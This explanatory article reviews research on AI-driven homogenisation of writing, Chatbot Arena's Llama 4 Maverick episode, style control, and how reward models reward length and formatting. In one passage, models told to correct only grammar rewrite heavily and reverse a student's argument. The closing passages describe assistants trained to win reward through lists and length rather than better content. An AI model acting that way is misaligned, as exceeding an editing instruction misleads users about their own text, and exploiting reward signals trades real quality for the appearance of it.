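Bestvater and colleagues also counted how often four habits typical of AI text appear on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. One is the Oxford comma, the comma before "and" in a list. Another is AI vocabulary, a set of 27 words and phrases that includes "delve" but also ordinary words such as "key" and "essential". The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

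| Period | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | "Not just X, it's Y" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Late 2023 | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| Early 2024 | 5.3 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| Late 2024 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Early 2025 | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Late 2025 | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| Early 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

The four habits spread at different times. AI vocabulary made nearly all its gains by early 2024. Em dashes showed no clear rise until 2025, but by early 2026 they were more than twice as common as in late 2024. "Not just X, it's Y" doubled during 2023, peaked in late 2025 and then slipped back. This pattern fits a succession of models with different habits better than it fits people slowly absorbing a single AI style, whose features would probably have risen at similar times. The starting figures are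 uncertain, though, because a crawl from early 2023 can't have contained many pages from the few months since ChatGPT's release.

AI pages alone could account for the whole rise in em dashes. If a third of the text comes from AI and people still use 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words, as in early 2023, the AI text would have to contain about 22 per 10,000 words to bring the overall rate to 11.2. That is one every 450 words, which is not many for a chatbot. People may be using more dashes too, but these counts can't separate the two causes. They show adoption of AI, and perhaps a change in what readers are used to seeing.

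Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested for convergence more directly, using a sample of websites from the Internet Archive. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they tested six common beliefs about AI's effect on the web and found support for two, that sites had become more similar in meaning and that they had become more positive in tone. But the paper's abstract, reproduced in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), reports no statistically significant evidence of a fall in stylistic diversity.

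This looks like the reverse of what Sourati and colleagues found, which was that the meaning survived and the style narrowed. The models' tasks may explain the difference. Sourati and colleagues gave models finished human texts, while a model that writes a web page from scratch often chooses the content as well. AI text could also be uniform without narrowing the web's overall range of styles, because a large block of distinctive AI text can widen the spread of the whole pool, as the earlier arithmetic on formality showed.

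Dolezal and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, the same figure that Bestvater and colleagues got for dated pages in July 2026. The match provides less support than it seems to, because both teams used detectors from Pangram and they measured different things a year apart.

### Press releases, complaints and job advertisements

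Liang and colleagues studied more formal writing from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated the AI share of each collection as a whole instead of classifying individual texts. By the second half of 2024, they estimated that AI had written or substantially modified about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The share was 24 percent in corporate press releases on Newswire, 16 percent on PRNewswire and 14 percent in United Nations press releases. For text written before ChatGPT's release, the method gave figures of up to about 3 percent, which is a rough guide to its error.

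LinkedIn job advertisements had a much lower share, 3 to 4 percent overall by October 2023, though it reached 10 to 15 percent for some kinds of job at small firms founded after 2015. Large firms have staff to write their advertisements and may reuse old ones, so a chatbot saves them less work.

In all four kinds of writing, growth slowed or stopped from the second half of 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use AI may already have been using it, or that text from newer models had become harder to detect. General saturation is unlikely, because the share of AI-marked .com pages doubled between late 2024 and early 2026, and the estimated share of AI-assisted biomedical abstracts more than doubled between 2024 and December 2025.

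This evidence shows that people have adopted AI writing tools, but not that their writing has become more alike. Press releases were formulaic long before ChatGPT, and those written with chatbots may be no more alike than the ones they replaced. Liang and colleagues suggest that job seekers may now see more uniform advertisements, but did not measure this. Complaints were slightly more likely to contain AI text in areas with fewer graduates (19.9 percent, against 17.4). A formal default style may be the main attraction for someone who has never written to a regulator.

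### Conference papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Average word length stayed close to 5.2 characters for almost four decades, then rose to 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. The typical paper's Flesch score, where lower means harder to read, fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026.

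A change of topic can't explain all of this. A classifier that used only words with no subject matter, such as "of", "is" and "across", could distinguish well between papers from 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 (0.86, where 0.5 is chance). The same method barely distinguished papers from before and after 2014 (0.58). The recent papers used "of" less, which suggests that authors were shortening phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" to "user interface adaptation".

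Kosch and colleagues argue that AI accelerated this trend but did not start it. They date the break in the use of long words to the 2021 papers, which authors submitted in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021 and more than doubled in size over the next five years, which brought in new authors. But most of the change came later. Word length rose about four times as much between 2023 and 2026 as between 2020 and 2023. A measure of vocabulary variety fell slightly in the earlier period, then rose by 40 percent in the later one. Dashes between words, which had stayed between 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000 words for over four decades, jumped to 2.1 in 2026, soon after em dash use rose sharply on the web.

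The researchers conclude that their results contradict the claim that AI reduces linguistic diversity, because papers now use a wider vocabulary. But they measured variety within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the three leave notes. Sourati and colleagues also found that the averages of their complexity features rose after ChatGPT's release.

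The better evidence on convergence from CHI is the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers from a sample of 25. This share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. The rise was small, and it began too early for chatbots to have started it. Such counts are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of this one treated the publisher's copyright notice, which was in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020, as the authors' prose. The norm in CHI papers, in the sense of what most authors do, has changed, but the papers show little sign of convergence.

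### Student reports

The student reports are easier to interpret because the assignment stayed the same, with students choosing from the same four datasets every semester. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,619 reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. The researchers measured 67 grammatical features and trained a classifier to tell apart student reports from before ChatGPT, articles by statisticians and AI-generated academic text. The classifier correctly identified 99 percent of test documents.

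Reports from 2024 and 2025 moved towards a mixture of AI and expert style, and the details suggest that AI was the source. Average word length and the use of participles such as "highlighting", both typically high in AI text, each rose by about 0.9 standard deviations. Habits typical of the experts, such as using "is" as the main verb, became rarer. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, and "underscore" from none to 35. However, the AI texts in the comparison were continuations of published research articles, so part of the shift could be towards academic prose in general.

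Colando and colleagues report that the shift was greatest in introductions and conclusions. This is clear for conclusions, where the classifier's average probability for the old student style fell from 75 to 61 percent. For introductions, it fell from 33 to 27 percent, which is a smaller drop in percentage points than in the results sections and is large only relative to its low starting point.

The average student report has therefore moved towards AI style, most likely because students used AI. Colando and colleagues did not test whether the reports became more alike, and a class may be more varied than before if some students rely on a chatbot and others avoid it. The shift also doesn't show that anyone approves of the new style, since the instructions required students to use their own words and the analysis did not include grades.

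### When a shared model leads to a single style

None of these datasets can show what happens if most people write with the same few models for many years. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked through this case mathematically. They describe a writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often the writer uses bullet points. At each step, the writer moves part of the way towards a target:

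new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × chatbot's style

Here α is how fast the writer adapts, and λ is how strongly the writer conforms to the chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the chatbot never changes, each writer eventually settles at their own target. Suppose one employee prefers to use bullet points in 10 percent of notes and another in 50 percent, while the chatbot uses them in 90 percent. With λ = 0.5, the employees end up at 50 and 70 percent. Both have moved towards the chatbot, and the gap between them has halved from 40 points to 20. For any two writers with the same λ, the gap shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. It disappears only if they conform completely or already preferred the same style.

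In the equations, variety doesn't keep shrinking when developers train new models on text that people wrote with the old ones, although many people worry that it will and Sourati and colleagues predict it. Retraining moves the chatbot towards the writers' average, so the writers settle around a different point, but if they all have the same λ, the gaps between them are as large as with a fixed chatbot. This result relies on the generous assumption that retraining reproduces the average of what people write. If training also favours common phrasings over rare ones, each round could narrow the range further.

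A chatbot that adapts to each user preserves more variety. The gap then shrinks to (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) of its original size, where ρ is the weight the chatbot gives to the user's own writing when it updates. If λ and ρ are both 0.5, two thirds of the gap remains instead of half.

Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate λ from real writing. Because variance depends on the square of the gap, the 21 to 50 percent falls in variance in the rewriting experiment correspond roughly to λ between 0.11 and 0.29, which is far from a single style. The equations leave out the influence of colleagues and editors. They also don't allow λ to be negative, so they cannot represent people who deliberately move away from AI style, as some did with "delve".

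The researchers then asked how much conformity writers would choose for themselves. In their simplest case, every writer values matching the common style at b, staying close to their own preferred style at c, and standing out from other writers at θ. When one writer conforms, the others have less to stand out against, but the writer has no reason to count that cost. If writers' quirks are unrelated to one another and b is more than twice θ, then

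λ that writers choose = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ that is best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose λ = 2/3 when 1/2 would be best, which leaves them with less than half the variety they would have at 1/2. If θ is zero, the two formulas agree, so the level writers choose is also the best one for them. θ may be close to zero for leave requests, where few people want to stand out, but this is much less likely for fiction. The calculation includes only the writers' interests, so it leaves out those of a manager who reads twenty leave notes a week and would like them all to look the same.

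## One writing assistant given to Indian and American writers

It is hard to tell from published texts alone whether AI caused a change in style, because the writers and topics change too. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who gets a writing assistant. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) did this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

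In the assisted group, 36 Indians and 29 Americans wrote with an autocomplete tool. Whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, the tool requested up to ten more words from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, and showed them in grey. Participants could press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing. They couldn't ask for a different style, as they could with a chatbot, so they saw the model's defaults. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It suggested Indian options only once the participant's own words indicated them.

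### How far the texts moved

To measure similarity, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They compared two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two texts' lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Texts from the same country also became more alike with AI, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States).

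To see which group's writing had moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers in one country with unassisted writers in the other. The tool brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American ones by d = 0.22, and American texts closer to unassisted Indian ones by d = 0.12. The claim that writing moved "toward Western styles" relies heavily on this small gap, and the researchers report no test of whether it could be due to chance. Their other tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every pair of texts as independent, even though the 2,784 pairs from unassisted writers came from only 53 people.

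Indian participants also used the tool more, which may account for some of the gap. It supplied 53 percent of the characters in their texts, compared with 42 percent in the American ones. Agarwal and colleagues reply that adjusting for this would be a mistake because heavier reliance is part of how such a tool affects Indian users. That is reasonable for studying what happens when a company releases one tool in both countries, but less helpful for working out how American the suggestions were.

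The researchers also trained a classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6 percent on unassisted texts and 83.5 percent on assisted ones. On the leave emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 percent without assistance to 60 percent with it. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55 percent. The emails don't mention favourite dishes or festivals, so most of the lost clues were probably stylistic, although people's reasons for taking leave may also have differed.

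However, a classifier would also fail if both groups had moved towards a third style. The phrases the tool suggested most often for the emails included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", which are no more American than Indian. The emails may have converged on the model's default style of business English.

Vocabulary is the clearest sign that the Indian participants' writing moved toward the Americans' and not the reverse. Without AI, Indian participants repeated words more than Americans did (d = 0.41). With AI, their vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', which hardly changed. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

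*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) extends the question from short suggestions to whole drafts, which are closer to what a chatbot produces. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that when a model rewrote research abstracts, it weakened the traces of the writers' native languages. The loss was greater than the difference between abstracts written before and after AI writing tools arrived. The paper treats this loss as an upper limit because few researchers have a model rewrite every abstract in full.

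### Diwali with and without suggestions

One Indian participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, setting off crackers and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had the AI tool, liked Diwali for its lights and sweets and called it a time "filled with happiness and warmth". A text on biryani written without the tool mentioned the Malabar style of cooking, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with it praised the dish's "rich flavors" and aromatic rice. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the tool led Indians to describe their own culture as an outsider would.

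The examples fit that argument but don't prove it. Different people wrote the two texts in each pair, so nobody knows what the assisted writers would have written alone. The assisted Diwali text also mentions lamps and fireworks. In another pair, about the South Indian new year festival Ugadi, it is the assisted text that describes prayers and a ritual offering of food.

The evidence that the tool changed people's choices is weaker still. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with the tool chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without it. Indian public figures appeared in 44 percent of assisted texts and 54 percent of unassisted ones. With so few people, both differences could easily be due to chance.

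### Who saved more time

The tool cut the average time per task from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35 percent) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30 percent). The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant, but the paper's abstract states that Americans gained more.

That claim depends on a different measure, which divides a participant's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, they score 0.2 and 0.1. The measure penalises people for accepting suggestions and also includes the speed they would have had without help.

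Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often than Americans, in 63.5 percent of tasks compared with 59.4 percent. But their test treats 100 random resamples of the data as new data. The results varied by four or five points from one resample to the next, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The paper shows that Indians relied on the tool more, but it doesn't show that they benefited less from it.

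### Why shared help makes texts alike

A model can make texts more alike even without a foreign slant. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, to write 300 essays on topics such as what students should learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When writing with a model, they could request five possible continuations at a time.

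The researchers summarised each essay as a list of main points and calculated how much its wording overlapped with that of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT, the tuned model, made essays significantly more alike. People accepted about 70 percent of suggestions from either model, and each supplied about a third of the text, so heavier use doesn't explain the difference. But InstructGPT's five continuations resembled one another more than GPT-3's did (0.20, against 0.11).

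This supports the view that post-training narrows a model's style, which the work on "delve" also suggested. It can't show whether example answers or preference data caused the narrowing, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke, so they could separate people's own words from the model's. The extra repetition came from InstructGPT's text. The sentences people typed themselves were as varied as when they worked alone.

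People can also converge without copying any of a model's sentences. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the United Kingdom write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, some for up to five, and some had no AI. The website blocked copying and pasting, but access to one idea still made stories 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others on a 100-point scale, and access to up to five made them 0.72 points more similar. The unassisted stories' similarity scores spanned a range of 8.1 points. The stories probably converged because people built on the ideas they were given, and GPT-4's ideas were similar to each other.

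de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 such studies and found that AI tends to make people's work more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334, which publication bias did not explain. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an assisted score picked at random would be higher than an unassisted one about 59 percent of the time. The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport, in contrast to listing creative uses for a paperclip. The review is about similarity of meaning, so it says little about layout or tone.

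AI assistance does not always make writing more alike. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no convergence in essays by students who had access to AI. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), which compared 6,875 essays, found that AI made some features of the essays more uniform but increased the variation in how many perspectives they covered. The same model also increased the variation in depth of argument when given a more specific prompt, though it had reduced that variation with a less specific one.

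### Better writing, especially from weaker writers

Doshi and Hauser asked 600 people to rate the stories without telling them which writers had been offered AI. Access to five AI ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0 percent. The writers who gained most were the least creative, as measured by a test of how many unrelated words they could think of. Readers found their stories up to 26.6 percent better written and 22.6 percent more enjoyable, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

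Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get less variety. The dilemma may be milder than it sounds, because five AI ideas improved the stories more than one did without making them any more alike. Offering people several options could therefore preserve some variety without lowering quality.

Other research also finds benefits. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 44 studies and found that people working with AI did better on creative tasks than people working alone (g = 0.54, a measure close to d), especially if they were not experts. The plausible range is wide, from 0.27 to 0.81, and there were signs of publication bias. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* reports that ChatGPT has improved both speed and quality in professional writing. For someone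 sending a clear leave request in a second language, these gains may matter far more than a slight loss of variety across the company.

### Neutral essays and reversed meanings

Some of the changes affect what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 participants to have access to GPT-4o-mini and let them use it as they liked; 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been.

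The heavy users weren't a random group, however. People with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and they would have written more neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. This suggests that people may keep a default style even when they notice that it isn't theirs.

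Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether it is safer to write a draft first and ask only for corrections. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

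The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. When told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. When told to correct only grammar, they sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but still concluded that America was not ready, which no longer follows.

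The feedback covered content as well as wording, which may have encouraged the models to go beyond grammar, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that including it made the models' edits less homogenising. The paper doesn't establish how often a grammar check reverses a claim, which is what a user would most want to know.

### Three newer models and 300 stories

GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and the models that revised the student essays were small and cheap. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, March 2026) tested three larger models, which have since been replaced by newer versions. The test used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. Each model revised every story three times, once after being told to improve it, once to rewrite it, and once to improve it while preserving the author's voice.

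He measured 13 features of style, including word length, commas, contractions and first-person pronouns. When the three models were asked to improve the stories, each feature shifted in the same direction under all three. Contractions fell by 31 percent, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. The table gives the average absolute change, measured in d. The last column shows how often a program could match an "improved" story to its original by style alone, compared with 0.3 percent by chance.

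| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Preserve the voice" | Matched to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The agreement on 13 features is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because five of them are overlapping measures of vocabulary. A shared direction also doesn't prove convergence, but the stories became less varied too. Across a larger set of 58 features, variation between stories fell in 78 percent for Claude, 74 percent for Gemini and 60 percent for GPT-5.4.

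Asking a model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third, but had little effect on the loss of first-person pronouns. The request could also backfire. When one narrator wrote of becoming worried about a stranger online, Claude changed it to "Something inside me shifted".

The two papers on revision disagree about whether the models changed the meaning of the texts, even though they used the same embedding model. Abdulhai and colleagues treat large shifts in the embeddings as changes in meaning. van Nuenen found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and concluded that the models had mostly changed the style. Embeddings reflect both meaning and style, so they can't resolve the disagreement. The reversed argument about self-driving cars is better evidence of changed meaning, but it is a single example.

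### Reviews of scientific papers

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for effects outside the laboratory, in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A detector had classified 21 percent of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference banned such reviews. To compare reviews of the same papers, the researchers chose about 9,000 papers that had one review written by a person and one by AI.

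The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, a difference of 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The reviews differed more in the criteria they emphasized. Human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to name clarity as a weakness, while AI reviews were 136 percent more likely to mention reproducibility.

These reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who broke the rule may have been busier or less interested in the paper, and might have been more lenient even without AI. If they let a model judge the paper as well as write the review, the result reflects delegated judgement more than style. Still, a paper that gets an AI review may be judged by different standards from one that doesn't.

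### After the assistant is gone

The experiments with random assignment are good evidence that an assistant can change people's writing while they use it. They don't show whether an Indian participant would describe Diwali differently a month later, writing alone. Most lasted a single session, and the rewriting tests involved no new writing by people.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* did include a later test, in which students who had used AI for one essay wrote another without it a week later. The signs of AI that a detector had found in the first essays were gone. The students evidently didn't go on writing like a chatbot, though a detector could easily miss a few borrowed words or a slightly more formal tone.

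De Rooij and Biskjaer found that people's ideas remained more alike in the few studies that tested them again after they had used AI. They told Dolan that this evidence was preliminary. It also concerns ideas, which may last longer than style because a person can remember a suggestion and put it in their own words. A better test of style would be to give some office workers an assistant for several months, then compare the emails they write without it with those of colleagues who never had one.

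## Llama 4 Maverick and the leaderboard that rewarded formatting

Developers need to know which answers people prefer, and the best-known public source of this information is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which companies quote when they launch a model. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for chat, but it released a different version to the public.

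### Two versions of one model

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed that Meta's own materials described the ranked version, which developers couldn't access, as "optimized for conversationality".

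The site's operators, then known as LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the tuned version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tuned version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. The version that Meta released came 32nd when the operators tested it. The tuned version fell from second to fifth under "style control", which adjusts for length and formatting.

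The drop to 32nd was less dramatic than it looks, because neighbouring models often had only slightly different scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses benchmark results instead of votes, placed the released model 15th of the 101 models it then tracked.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and promised to update its rules. Meta does not seem to have broken an explicit rule. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Later that month, in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could get near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that trying too hard to do well on such rankings had "led us astray", because it had not resulted in the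 product that people used most or liked best.

### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. Each AI model gets a single number for its strength, β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

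P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two models of equal strength should each win 50 percent of the time. The site finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then displays them on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

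Giving each model a single number hides disagreement among voters. If half the voters choose A over B 80 percent of the time, and the other half choose B over A just as often, the two models get the same strength. The formula also counts a vote for a correct answer the same as a vote for a nicely laid-out one.

### Style control

LMSYS, the group that ran the site in 2024, tried to separate the two kinds of vote. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the difference in strength:

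P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

s = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so answers of 500 and 520 words count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 words are far apart. LMSYS then normalised the features to put them on a common scale, and estimated the four coefficients from the votes together with the strengths. It can do this because a model's answers vary from one contest to the next. If A beats B more often in the contests where A's answer is longer, the formula credits length and not A.

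| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Say that two equally strong models explain how to ask for a week's leave. A's answer is twice as long as B's and has three times as many list items, headers and bold phrases. Suppose that each of these differences comes to 1 after normalising. Then

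s = 0 + 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323

and A wins 58 percent of the votes. To draw level, B would need a lead in strength of about 56 Elo points.

If A's answer were longer but had no extra formatting, A would still win 56 percent. So voters mainly rewarded length, and formatting added less than two percentage points. The formatting coefficients are roughly two to four times as large when the formula leaves out length, presumably because heavily formatted answers tend to be long.

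Effects of this size can reorder a crowded ranking. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the adjustment may also remove credit for real quality. A model may write longer answers on the questions it knows most about, or because it explains its reasoning, and the formula would then attribute to length some votes that the model won for its content. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

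Style control also leaves much of the gap between the two versions of Maverick unexplained. If length and formatting accounted for all of it, the adjustment should have moved the tuned version much closer to 32nd place than to fifth. The tuned version's answers may have been better in substance, or voters may have liked something about its style that the four features don't measure.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined the second possibility in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that same month. They added two factors to the formula: the number of emojis in each answer and its tone, as classified by a Gemini model. With these included, the tuned Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but that figure wasn't adjusted for length or for which models write cheerfully. In the full formula, even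 the largest tone coefficient was less than a fifth of the length coefficient of 0.238. The emoji coefficient was slightly negative (−0.004), so Maverick's emojis probably didn't win it many votes.

### How the same taste enters training

Reward models learn from the same kind of vote, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula. The only change is that each answer gets a score, where the leaderboard gives each model a strength. Training an assistant on those scores can turn a modest majority taste into a near-universal habit. A common method adjusts the assistant to maximise

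average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and λ sets the penalty for changing them. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward / λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The rewards for the two answers about leave differ by 0.323. If the starting model writes each answer half the time, the trained model would write the longer one 58 percent of the time with λ = 1, the same as its share of the votes. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used λ = 0.04 as its standard setting, which would raise that to more than 99.9 percent. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, but it also moves the model toward the longer answer.

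Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three collections of preference data. On general questions with human judgments, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27 percent for conversations and 53 percent for technical questions, where answers were already near the maximum length.

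Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each answer only by how close it came to a target length. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's answers 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for training with the reward model. On the other two collections, the formula did slightly better than the reward model.

The judges may have preferred longer answers, which can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length (141 tokens against 118), but the judges preferred them only 48 percent of the time. Training for length seems to have improved something else, perhaps the amount of useful detail.

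The people who judged the general questions only mildly preferred longer answers, choosing them 55.7 percent of the time. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with the answers' length. The model learned little from most of the comparisons and may have relied on a small set of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won.

Balancing the data so that long answers won no more often than short ones had mixed results. On general questions, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted people's choices correctly 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On technical questions, it shortened answers to 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary training, and the judges preferred the shorter answers 57 percent of the time.

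Very few examples are enough to make a reward model favour formatted answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 comparisons in which no answer contained lists or bold text. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting and labelled the formatted one as better. They tested the reward model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting.

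Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51 percent of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons that favoured lists, 0.7 percent of the data, raised this to 77.5 percent. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. Assistants trained with such reward models used more lists and bold text, since adding a list is easier for a model than improving an argument. The increase was greater when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training.

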